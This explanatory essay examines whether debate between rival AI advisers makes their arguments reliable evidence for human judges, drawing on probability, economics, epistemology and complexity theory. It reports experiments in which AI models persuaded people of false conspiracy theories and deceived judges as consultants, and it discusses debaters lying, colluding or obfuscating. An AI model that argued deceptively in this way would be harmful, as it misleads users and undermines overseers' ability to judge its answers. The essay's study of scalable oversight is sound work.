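# Whether debate between rival AI advisers makes their arguments evidence again

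## Why a skilled adviser's arguments may carry no evidence, and what debate is meant to change

Debate is meant to get reliable answers from AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who use them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. The judge is a person, or a weaker AI system standing in for one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to grade directly. Several research groups have since tested it with human and AI judges.

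People usually treat a convincing argument as a reason to believe its conclusion, which works well as long as convincing arguments are easier to find for true conclusions than for false ones. But an AI adviser, meaning any AI system that gives a person arguments for or against a conclusion, might become skilled enough to argue convincingly for anything. Its success in convincing someone would then be evidence of its skill, but not of whether the conclusion is true. Debate is meant to address this problem.

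### Evidence as a ratio

An observation is evidence for a claim when it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio measures by how much: it is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence. James Hawthorne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, shows that evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis through this ratio and in no other way. Where the observation is that an argument convinced the judge, the rule reads:

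$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{convinced})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{convinced})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{convinced}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{convinced}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose a judge gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and an adviser can convince the judge of it nine times in ten, whether or not it is true. Out of 100 such claims, 30 are true and 70 are false, and the adviser convinces the judge of 27 of the true ones and 63 of the false ones. The judge now believes 90 claims, of which 27, or 30%, are true. The arguments changed the judge's mind about 90 claims, but each claim is still 30% likely to be true.

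An adviser who does worse with falsehoods is more useful, as the table shows.

| Convinces the judge if the claim is true | Convinces the judge if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | A 30% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| 30% | 10% | 3 | 56% |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 32% |

When an adviser that rarely convinces anyone does succeed, its success can be as much evidence as that of an adviser that usually convinces people. The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the adviser's chance of convincing someone of a true claim and its chance of convincing them of a false one. An adviser that moves from the second row to the last becomes more persuasive on every kind of claim but less informative.

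In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes a case where the ratio was near 1. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's books, which rewrote ancient history, and found them obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too, and so on through several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe historians. Their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false, yet each seemed practically proven. In effect he had estimated the bottom number in the ratio, and found that false arguments about ancient history convinced him about as often as true ones. He decided to ignore such arguments and keep his prior, which meant siding with the professors of archaeology. Alexander limits this policy to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He admits that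 people who cannot be argued out of anything will never discover that one of their basic beliefs is wrong.

A ratio of exactly 1 is an extreme case. The short essay *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* argues that for many false claims, an arguer with ordinary resources cannot make a convincing case, so the existence of a convincing case still correlates with truth. That seems right about human arguers, but a more able adviser can make a convincing case for more false claims.

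Experiments with recent models have found ratios uncomfortably close to 1. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had been further trained to remove its safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued against the theory, and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The sizes of these shifts did not differ statistically significantly, even though a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Very large shifts were more common when the model argued against the theory, with 16% of participants moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Since nearly all the theories were false, a shift of that size was roughly twice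 as probable when the model was arguing for the truth.

Instructions made a large difference. Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments, raised belief in the conspiracies by 4.6 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against them. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote a conspiracy, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 readily moved people in both directions. A judge who knew that an adviser worked under a strict rule of accuracy could take its success as evidence, but the participants could not tell which kind of adviser they had.

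### Checking an argument and being convinced by it

An argument can help a judge in two ways. If the judge verifies the steps, the adviser's motives and skill don't matter, because a valid proof from a liar is still valid. A judge who can't verify the steps may instead treat being convinced as a sign that the conclusion is true. The calculation above concerns this second use, which superhuman skill at arguing threatens. Verification still works, provided the judge actually checks the steps.

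Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study when a person can safely accept an argument that they could not have produced. On their account, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI system answers. In their example, a conference organiser reviews a schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements, and the organiser picks one at random and compares it with fixed records, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J. An organiser who checked a random half of the requirements would catch a single conflict half the time, so a clean result would carry a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the schedule, assuming no mistakes in the checking. The adviser cannot lower that ratio by being eloquent, because the organiser chooses what to check and the records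 do not depend on the adviser. Clarifying questions may guide later checks, but Zhang and colleagues give them no weight as evidence.

Ordinary arguments seldom come with such guarantees. In the conspiracy experiment, the unguarded model made about 13 relevant, checkable claims per conversation, and over a quarter of those it made in favour of conspiracies were false. Participants could not check the claims while they talked. A judge in that position can easily mistake a step that sounds right for one they have checked, and every unchecked step gives a skilled adviser another chance to sway them.

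Longer arguments are also harder to check. A reviewer can easily compare two entries in a schedule but may lack the attention, knowledge or time to verify a long proof in one pass. It would help to have someone who knows as much as the adviser and gains by pointing out the one entry that does not match.

### The rules of debate

A second adviser can reverse a persuasive first adviser's effect on belief. After the conversations promoting a conspiracy, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them and had another copy of it rebut the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the researchers knew which side was usually false and directed the correction at it. Debate has to work when nobody outside the exchange knows which side needs correcting, so it has the advisers argue against each other.

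The basic game of Irving and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to reward whichever debater said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

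Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training method. Copies of a model would debate each other repeatedly, as earlier systems had learned Go by playing themselves, and the verdicts would serve as the reward. After training, a user could take the model's opening answer without holding a debate. They hoped that a model trained against a capable critic would learn not to open with an answer the critic could refute.

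Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them resigns, believing that no further statement could change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge feels certain, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before remembering the passport, and sure of Alaska before learning about the faster service.

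Each debater pursues only the line of argument it thinks strongest, so the judge never weighs the two destinations in full, and Bali's beaches and Alaska's summer temperatures don't come up. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali would still be a sufficient objection to Alaska. The possible arguments and replies on a question form a tree far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows one path through the tree, and if both debaters are strong, the end of that path indicates what the result would be if the whole tree were examined.

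The holiday exchange starts with a vague comparison and ends with a question about passport processing times, which a person can look up. Debate is supposed to narrow disputes in this way, so that the person can check a claim instead of relying on how convincing the arguments sound. This works only if the dispute comes down to something that can be checked. Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

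The opponent is meant to lower the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which false answers convince. A lone adviser recommending Bali can avoid mentioning the passport, but Bob can't count on Alice to avoid it too. Irving and colleagues assume that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, true answers should survive an opponent's criticism more often than false ones.

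In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Most later experiments have instead assigned one debater to defend the right answer and the other to defend a wrong one.

### Consultancy, the comparison case

Researchers measure what an opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, an arrangement that has no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge questions the consultant before choosing. The consultant's answer is assigned at random, so it is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI models on people's ratings of their output. When raters cannot tell true from false,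 that training rewards answers for sounding true.

Consultancy experiments provide real numbers for the calculation above. Michael and colleagues used questions about short stories that the consultant had read and the judge had not. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges were right in 74% of sessions overall, which implies that they accepted right answers about 88% of the time. A judge's being convinced therefore had a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.2. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges accepted 74% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones, a ratio of nearly 6. Because GPT-4 was worse at defending wrong answers, its success in convincing a judge was better evidence that the answer was right. The contrast is only suggestive because the samples were small, with 96 sessions for human consultants and 76 for GPT-4.

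Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made AI consultants more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. As the consultants won more often, an AI judge's accuracy fell, reaching 54% with the strongest. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, note that this judge sided with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Together, these figures imply that it accepted about 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.1, which is very near the one in the worked example. Julian Michael, in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, blames the judge, which he calls "way too exploitable". He has a point, because the ratio depends on the judge as well as the adviser,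 and either a gullible judge or a brilliant adviser can push it towards 1.

Human judges have done no better against a newer model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued for true or false statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. Before consultancy, 51% of the judges picked the true statement, and afterwards 49% did. The model defended true and false statements equally often, so accuracy near 50% means that judges accepted false statements about as readily as true ones.

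Consultancy is a harsh baseline, however, so debate can outperform it for reasons that have little to do with rebuttal. A consultant has to defend a false answer half the time, which an honest adviser would not do, so *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a version that doesn't force consultants to argue for falsehoods. The judge in consultancy also hears only one side. To address this, Arnesen and colleagues use what they call double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate sees the other's case. Debate's advantage over a single consultant may come simply from the judge hearing both sides, but if debate also beats double consultancy, the advocates' exposure to each other must be contributing something.

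### What debate needs in order to work

A lone adviser's success in persuading may not be evidence that its answer is true. Debate can restore that evidence only if competition makes true answers win more often than false ones, which requires that lies be easier to refute than to tell. Debaters must be able to find the flaw in a bad argument, and judges must recognise it once a debater points it out. This must still hold as the debaters become more skilled. The debaters must also be real opponents who neither collude nor share the same errors. Finally, somebody must be able to check something about the question, a condition that is hardest to meet for moral questions.

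## When competition between advisers makes a verdict informative

The likelihood ratio applies to a judge's verdict in a debate just as it does to a lone adviser's success. Economists studying courts and lobbying have worked out conditions under which rival advocates help a decision maker choose well, and philosophers have asked what an outsider can learn by watching experts disagree.

### The likelihood ratio of a verdict

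Suppose one debater defends a claim and the other denies it. Let $a$ be the probability that the judge accepts the claim if it is true, and $b$ the probability that the judge rejects it if it is false. The ratios for the two possible verdicts are:

$$\frac{P(\text{accept}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{accept}\mid\text{false})}=\frac{a}{1-b}\qquad\qquad\frac{P(\text{reject}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{reject}\mid\text{false})}=\frac{1-a}{b}$$

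If judges pick the true side 75% of the time whichever side is true, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.75 and an acceptance has a ratio of 3. Someone who gave the claim a 30% chance started with odds of 3 to 7. An acceptance moves those odds to 9 to 7, or about 56%, and a rejection moves them to 1 to 7, or about 13%. Even with judges this accurate, an accepted claim is only slightly more likely to be true than false, because most claims of this kind are false.

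An average accuracy of 75% does not determine the ratio, because judges may be more accurate when one side is right than when the other is.

| Accepts the claim if it is true | Rejects the claim if it is false | Ratio for an acceptance | 30% after an acceptance | 30% after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 3 | 56% | 13% |
| 90% | 60% | 2.25 | 49% | 7% |
| 60% | 90% | 6 | 72% | 16% |

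All three rows average 75%. When judges accept claims readily, as in the second row, their acceptances are weak evidence and their rejections are strong evidence. An average of 75% is compatible with any acceptance ratio of 2 or more. The average also depends on the share of claims that are true. The judges in the second row would score 75% on a test in which half the claims were true, but 69% if 30% were.

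How much a verdict tells us also depends on how hard the question is. Suppose the 75% comes from a test in which judges were right about 95% of the easy questions and 55% of an equal number of hard ones. On a hard question, a verdict has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and raises a 30% prior to 34%. Researchers can score verdicts only against an independent record of the right answers, so their figures come from questions that somebody has already settled. People would most like to use debate on questions that nobody has settled, and these are probably harder on average.

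A more subtle mistake is to count the judge's prior knowledge twice. A judge might ignore the debaters and always pick the answer that seemed likelier at the start. If those hunches are right 70% of the time, so are the verdicts, which looks like a ratio of 2.3. Suppose this judge rejects a claim that they thought was 30% likely. Someone who shares that prior and updates on the verdict using that ratio would conclude that the claim is only 16% likely, even though the verdict came from the same hunch as the 30% and added no information.

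Researchers can avoid this by comparing judges who held the same opinion before the debate and measuring how much more often they accept true claims than false ones. They can also ask the judge for a final probability instead of a verdict. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, the final one already includes the prior and needs no further adjustment.

### Rivals who can hide facts but not invent them

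The calculation measures what a given accuracy is worth, but doesn't explain why opposition should produce accuracy. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their analysis, the information parties provide is verifiable, so they can withhold facts but not invent them.

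Suppose a town council wants to buy a used bus, and the seller has an inspector's certificate grading it from 1 to 5. The seller can hide the certificate but not forge it. A sufficiently sceptical council doesn't need a rival seller to learn the grade. A seller with a 5 will show it, so a seller who shows nothing must have a 4 or less. A seller with a 4 will then show it too, and so on down the scale, until showing nothing can only mean a 1. The council can reason this way only if it knows that the certificate exists and that the seller wants the bus to look good. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the subject and the parties' preferences.

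A naive council takes what it sees at face value and reads nothing into silence, so a seller with a bad bus can fool it. A rival with a copy of the certificate prevents this, because the rival will show a low grade and the seller will show a high one. Whenever the council is about to make a mistake, one of the two stands to lose from it and can prove the council wrong. Milgrom and Roberts found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for knowledge and sophistication. Weaker competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision maker. For example, two sellers whose buses have the same faulty brakes will both keep quiet about them.

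A debate between two opposing answers guarantees opposed interests, since one debater always gains when the judge gets the answer right. The other assumptions are harder to meet. If the sellers could forge certificates, one would show a 5 and the other a 1, and the council would learn nothing. If the rival did not know that the certificate existed, it could neither produce it nor ask for it. Two copies of an AI model have most of the same information, which makes this problem less likely, but advisers who share a bias may overlook the same fact. The council must also understand what the certificate proves. Anyone can read a grade out of 5, but a judge may be unable to tell whether an argument about a drug's side effects is sound.

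Silence is harder to interpret when a party may have no evidence. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared an adversarial procedure, in which the parties make their cases to an impartial arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. Shin showed that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof on the right party.

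In an invented example, a builder and a customer are in dispute, and each is equally likely to be in the right. The builder has an 80% chance of holding decisive proof of what happened, and the customer has a 40% chance. Each shows the proof only if it helps their own case. If the builder is in the right, both stay silent 20% of the time, and if the customer is in the right, both stay silent 60% of the time. Silence therefore favours the customer by 3 to 1, so the arbitrator should put the burden of proof on the builder and rule for the customer when neither side shows proof. An arbitrator who does this will be right in 90% of cases. One who investigates alone, with a 60% chance of finding the proof, and otherwise guesses will be right in 80%.

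The whole gain depends on interpreting silence correctly. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, Block and Parker (2000) studied how people in a laboratory decided when the proceedings failed to bring out the decisive facts. Their decision makers did not reason as Shin had supposed, and those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial one to divide the amount at stake equally. If the arbitrator in the building dispute guessed after a silence, the adversarial procedure would be right 80% of the time, no more often than the solitary investigator. Debates between copies of one AI model have less to gain from this inference anyway. When both parties in the example have a 60% chance of holding the proof, silence favours neither, and accuracy is again 80%.

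### Rivals who decide what to find out

In the bus and building examples the evidence already exists, but Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica studied parties who begin with no private information and choose what to investigate. A prosecutor, for instance, faces a judge who will convict if guilt is at least 50% likely, and 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor may commission any forensic test but must report the result honestly. The test that wins the most convictions comes out positive for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant who tests positive is then 50% likely to be guilty, so a judge who understands the test and reasons correctly convicts 60 people, half of them innocent.

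A defence lawyer who can also commission tests would order another one on those 60 defendants. As long as the judge is unsure, the side that is currently losing can gain from more evidence, because it would lose anyway and the new evidence might change the verdict. The process stops only when the judge is certain. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) found that fully opposed parties reveal everything under certain conditions, and that in their model more competition cannot reduce the information revealed.

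The argument requires that each side can run any test that would help it. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that each party can choose any kind of evidence, including evidence correlated in any way with what the others gather, and can report its results verifiably. Under these assumptions, more competition tends to bring out more information. If only the prosecutor could use the laboratory, the defence could not ask for the second test and the judge would still convict 60 people. An AI debate comes closest to meeting these assumptions when each debater can look up a source or run a calculation that the judge trusts.

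Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, tested both arrangements in an experiment. With a single persuader, people behaved much as theory predicts. The persuader chose a noisy test like the prosecutor's, and the decision maker followed its recommendation. When two rivals revealed information in turn and in public, they disclosed more in total than the single persuader did. This directly supports the idea that opposition brings out information, but the rules prevented participants from lying about their results.

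Advisers may also have to give something up to provide evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that when two people start with different opinions, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. An adviser may therefore rely on other advisers' evidence to persuade the decision maker. If disclosing evidence means giving up a lot, one adviser's disclosure can make the others disclose less, and the decision maker can be worse off with more advisers. Debaters under a strict word limit face this kind of trade-off, since reporting one fact leaves less room for another.

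Costs also affect which evidence the parties look for. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court that weighs each side's most favourable piece of evidence against the other's, and an inquisitorial court that averages a sample. The parties are better informed than the court, but the court is neutral, and neither system is always better. A side that can search many more documents will usually find something more impressive, even if the documents as a whole favour neither side. Giving both debaters equal computing power would remove that particular distortion.

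Letting each side attack the other's case does not always help either. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modelled a court in which two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. They then let each party cross-examine the other to try to persuade the court that its opponent had withheld relevant evidence. Without suitable safeguards, this made the court's decisions worse. An AI debater might likewise win by making an honest opponent look evasive.

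### When the listener cannot verify anything

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. If two experts with exactly opposite interests can offer only cheap talk, they should be useless to a listener who understands their motives. If some statement made the listener more likely to choose answer A, the expert who wanted A would make it whether or not A was right, so it would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

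In laboratory experiments modelled on expert testimony, Boudreau and McCubbins found that competition between experts helped subjects make better decisions (*Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making*). This contradicted both the predictions of cheap-talk theory and critics of the adversarial legal system. One likely reason is that many people dislike lying even when it would benefit them. If so, the result may not apply to AI debaters, which could learn to lie freely if their training rewarded only winning.

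### What a novice can learn from watching experts argue

A listener who cannot check an expert's claims may still learn something from how the expert argues. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can decide which of two rival experts to trust without first becoming an expert. He called a statement esoteric if the novice has no way to tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice may be able to. Many of the statements in an expert's argument are esoteric, and the novice usually can't judge how strongly they support the conclusion either.

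Goldman therefore distinguishes two ways an argument can justify belief. Direct justification comes from checking the argument itself, and indirect justification comes from the expert's performance. The novice infers from the performance that one expert knows more than the other, and so is more likely to be right.

Goldman treats what he calls dialectical superiority as a fallible sign of expertise. Suppose that one expert has an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never rebuts anything in return. A novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the pattern suggests that the first expert has more information or better methods. Quick and smooth replies are a weaker sign, because well-coached witnesses can give them too. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's demeanour is especially untrustworthy where there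 is a lucrative market for it. Training AI debaters to win verdicts would create such a market.

Levy (2024) goes further in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, arguing that dialectical superiority lets a novice do little more than recognise people who know little about an issue or argue badly. Industry spokesmen who have prepared for a debate about climate change can answer every point smoothly. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to look better than genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. He suggests that such disputes probably persist because both sides seem to have good arguments and replies.

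Levy's objection is weaker when the debaters are copies of one AI model. Neither copy is better prepared, so if one performs better, the likely explanations are chance and the side it had to defend. The judge doesn't need to infer who is the greater expert. But the true side is not always easier to defend, since a false answer may fit common sense better or take less time to explain. Two very capable debaters might also both have a plausible reply to everything, and then the pattern Goldman describes would not appear.

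### Goldman's other signs of expertise

Goldman lists four further kinds of evidence: agreement from other experts, appraisals of the rivals' expertise (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Agreement adds less than people often suppose. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim, and write X and Y for the fact that each believes it. Goldman uses the following calculation:

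$$\frac{P(X\text{ and }Y\mid\text{true})}{P(X\text{ and }Y\mid\text{false})}=\frac{P(X\mid\text{true})}{P(X\mid\text{false})}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,\text{true})}{P(Y\mid X,\text{false})}$$

If Y would follow X 80% of the time whether or not the claim was true, the last fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. In the same way, a thousand people who obediently repeat a guru's opinion add no evidence to it. Y's agreement can add something only if Y would sometimes reject a false claim that X accepts.

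The same formula applies to a panel of judges. If two judges are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, two acceptances have a likelihood ratio of 9 and raise a prior of 30% to 79%. If they watched the same debate and would fall for the same misleading argument, the ratio may stay close to 3. Levy adds that a novice can rarely tell whether experts are independent enough, because scientists constantly rely on one another for good reasons, and it takes expertise in a field to know when they do so too much.

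Evidence about interests is easier to obtain. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In a debate, though, both sides have the same stake in winning, so their motives give the judge no reason to prefer either. Their concessions may be more useful. Levy notes in passing that choosing between rival answers may take less expertise than working one out from scratch, partly because the adjudicator can build on points the experts agree on. If a debater admits something that hurts its own case, and the two debaters are not working together, the judge has some reason to believe the admission.

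Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess today can become one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have said what was wrong with the engine can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Goldman admits a juror can't investigate the records of rival expert witnesses during a trial.

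Researchers can compile a track record for debate by holding debates on questions with an answer key and counting how often the verdict is right. They could also hold debates about future events and score the verdicts once the outcomes are known, which would at least test the method on questions that nobody could answer at the time. The record supplies $a$ and $b$ for similar questions and debaters. Researchers would need a new record for a model that argues much better than the ones already tested.

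## Whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one

A track record shows how often debate has worked on settled questions. To expect it to work on unsettled ones, we need a reason why the true side should have an advantage. Irving and colleagues offer one as their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a ..." They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that two debaters who play as well as possible will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that debaters can learn to play this way through self-play.

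The assumption combines three claims, and a lie can survive if any of them fails. Suppose a company presents a 5,000-line spreadsheet to argue that a new factory would be profitable, when it would actually lose money.

- A flaw exists: some figure or formula in the spreadsheet is wrong.
- An opponent can find it: an auditor can locate the error without spending years on the search.
- A judge can see it: when the auditor points to the error, the directors understand that it changes the conclusion.

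Most debate theory is about whether a flaw exists. It usually assumes that the judge will recognise one, and only later work limits how much effort the opponent can spend finding it.

### How a dispute narrows

Suppose Alice claims that a city spent $50 million last year, and Bob denies it. The city has ten departments, each with ten programmes, and each programme paid ten invoices, so the total depends on 1,000 invoices. The judge has time to add up a few columns of figures and look at one invoice.

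1. Alice states what each department spent, and the judge checks that the ten figures add up to $50 million.
2. Bob names a department whose figure he says is wrong, such as parks.
3. Alice states what each of the ten parks programmes spent. The judge checks the sum, and Bob names a programme.
4. Alice lists that programme's ten invoices. The judge checks the sum, Bob names an invoice, and the judge looks at it.

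If the total is false, Alice can choose which department's figure to falsify, but she has to falsify at least one, because ten correct figures cannot add up to a wrong total. The same is true at each level below, so Bob can always follow the error down to an invoice that doesn't match. If the total is true, Alice can state the correct figure every time, and whichever invoice Bob picks will match.

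The judge checks three sums and one invoice instead of 1,000 invoices. If only one invoice were false, a judge who picked one at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. With three more levels there would be a million invoices, but the judge would check only six sums and one invoice.

Alice must state her figures before Bob chooses among them. Otherwise she could wait for him to name parks, give the correct figure for parks and put the error elsewhere. Irving and colleagues measured the effect of such commitments in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that had learned to recognise digits from six visible pixels, was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two debaters, one arguing for the right digit and the other against it, then took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. The honest debater won 88.9%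 of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar did not have to name one and won if the judge made any mistake.

The spending example also depends on arithmetic. The judge can easily check that ten figures add up to the total, and so can be sure that if the total is wrong, at least one figure is wrong. The judge will find it harder to tell whether ten claims about a country's history together show that a war was avoidable. All ten might be true and the conclusion still false, and Bob would then have to persuade the judge that the inference is flawed.

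### What ideal debaters could settle

To find out how far narrowing can go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program cannot solve many hard problems alone, but with a single adviser it can handle those whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku.

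With two opposed debaters it can do much more. If Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", Alice can be sure of winning when she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement that works, and so on:

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots)=1$$

Here $q$ is the question, Alice makes the odd-numbered statements, Bob makes the even-numbered ones, and $H$ is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning "yes". Irving and colleagues showed that for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which ideal play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. It includes perfect play in many board games, if their length is limited.

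Counting prime numbers is another example. Alice states how many primes are below about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she has miscounted at least one half, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in two, and so on, until only one number is left after 20 halvings. The judge only has to add, subtract, and test whether that last number is prime.

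The judge may need to read very little of what the debaters write. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that for PSPACE problems, the number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must inspect grows only in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question in bits. In their method, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob gives the position of one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads that position and checks only that step.

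Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge has to read around 20 bits for a question a million bits long. The exact number depends on the computation that Alice has to write out. Their formula is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps in that computation, plus 3, which gives about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The judge has very little to read because the debaters do nearly all the work.

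These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, Bob must know how many primes each half contains, which was too hard for the judge to work out. The theorem also lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, but we can't choose what human judges are able to do. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. In effect, the theorem shows that for these problems every lie has a flaw that can be traced to a single checkable step, but it assumes that the opponent will find the flaw and the judge will recognise it.

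Some lies have no single false step. Suppose Alice says that she simulated tossing a fair coin 50 times and got heads every time. Each toss is plausible by itself, so Bob cannot say which one is wrong, although the whole sequence had about one chance in a quadrillion. A debater could bias a simulation of an economy or an epidemic in the same way, by choosing the random events to suit its case. Irving and colleagues had no general solution to this problem, which affects even ideal debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) gives protocols that can handle AI systems that behave randomly. These protocols also need much less computing power, since the honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. However, they apply to a more limited class of problems.

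How much work it takes to refute a lie depends on how the lie is built. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a claim that we would believe if most of the papers in a field supported it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob checks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If he checks ten, his chance is at least 94%.

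If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one misdescribed paper is enough to make her statement false, and Bob may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's case would fail if just a few of its sub-claims were wrong. Alice then has to offer sturdier arguments, and under these rules each debater does best by being honest and correct, whatever the other does. This proves the refutation assumption, but only for claims that have a sturdy argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that under earlier rules, a dishonest debater could, with little computation, build an argument that an honest opponent could refute only by solving an intractable problem.

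### When the truth takes longer to argue

In everyday life, refuting a lie seems harder than telling one. According to Brandolini's law, an internet adage from 2013, refuting bullshit takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Some debaters exploit this with the Gish gallop, making so many weak or false claims that their opponent has no time to answer them all.

The rules of debate are meant to make a gallop of false claims a losing tactic. In human debating competitions, a speaker loses credit for leaving an argument unanswered. In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, exposing one flaw is enough to win, so a debater who makes 50 false claims gives the opponent 50 chances to win. This works only if judges follow the rule. Irving and colleagues worry that if a debater makes a stirring point and a dull one, and the opponent shows that the dull one is misleading, the judge may still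 believe the stirring one.

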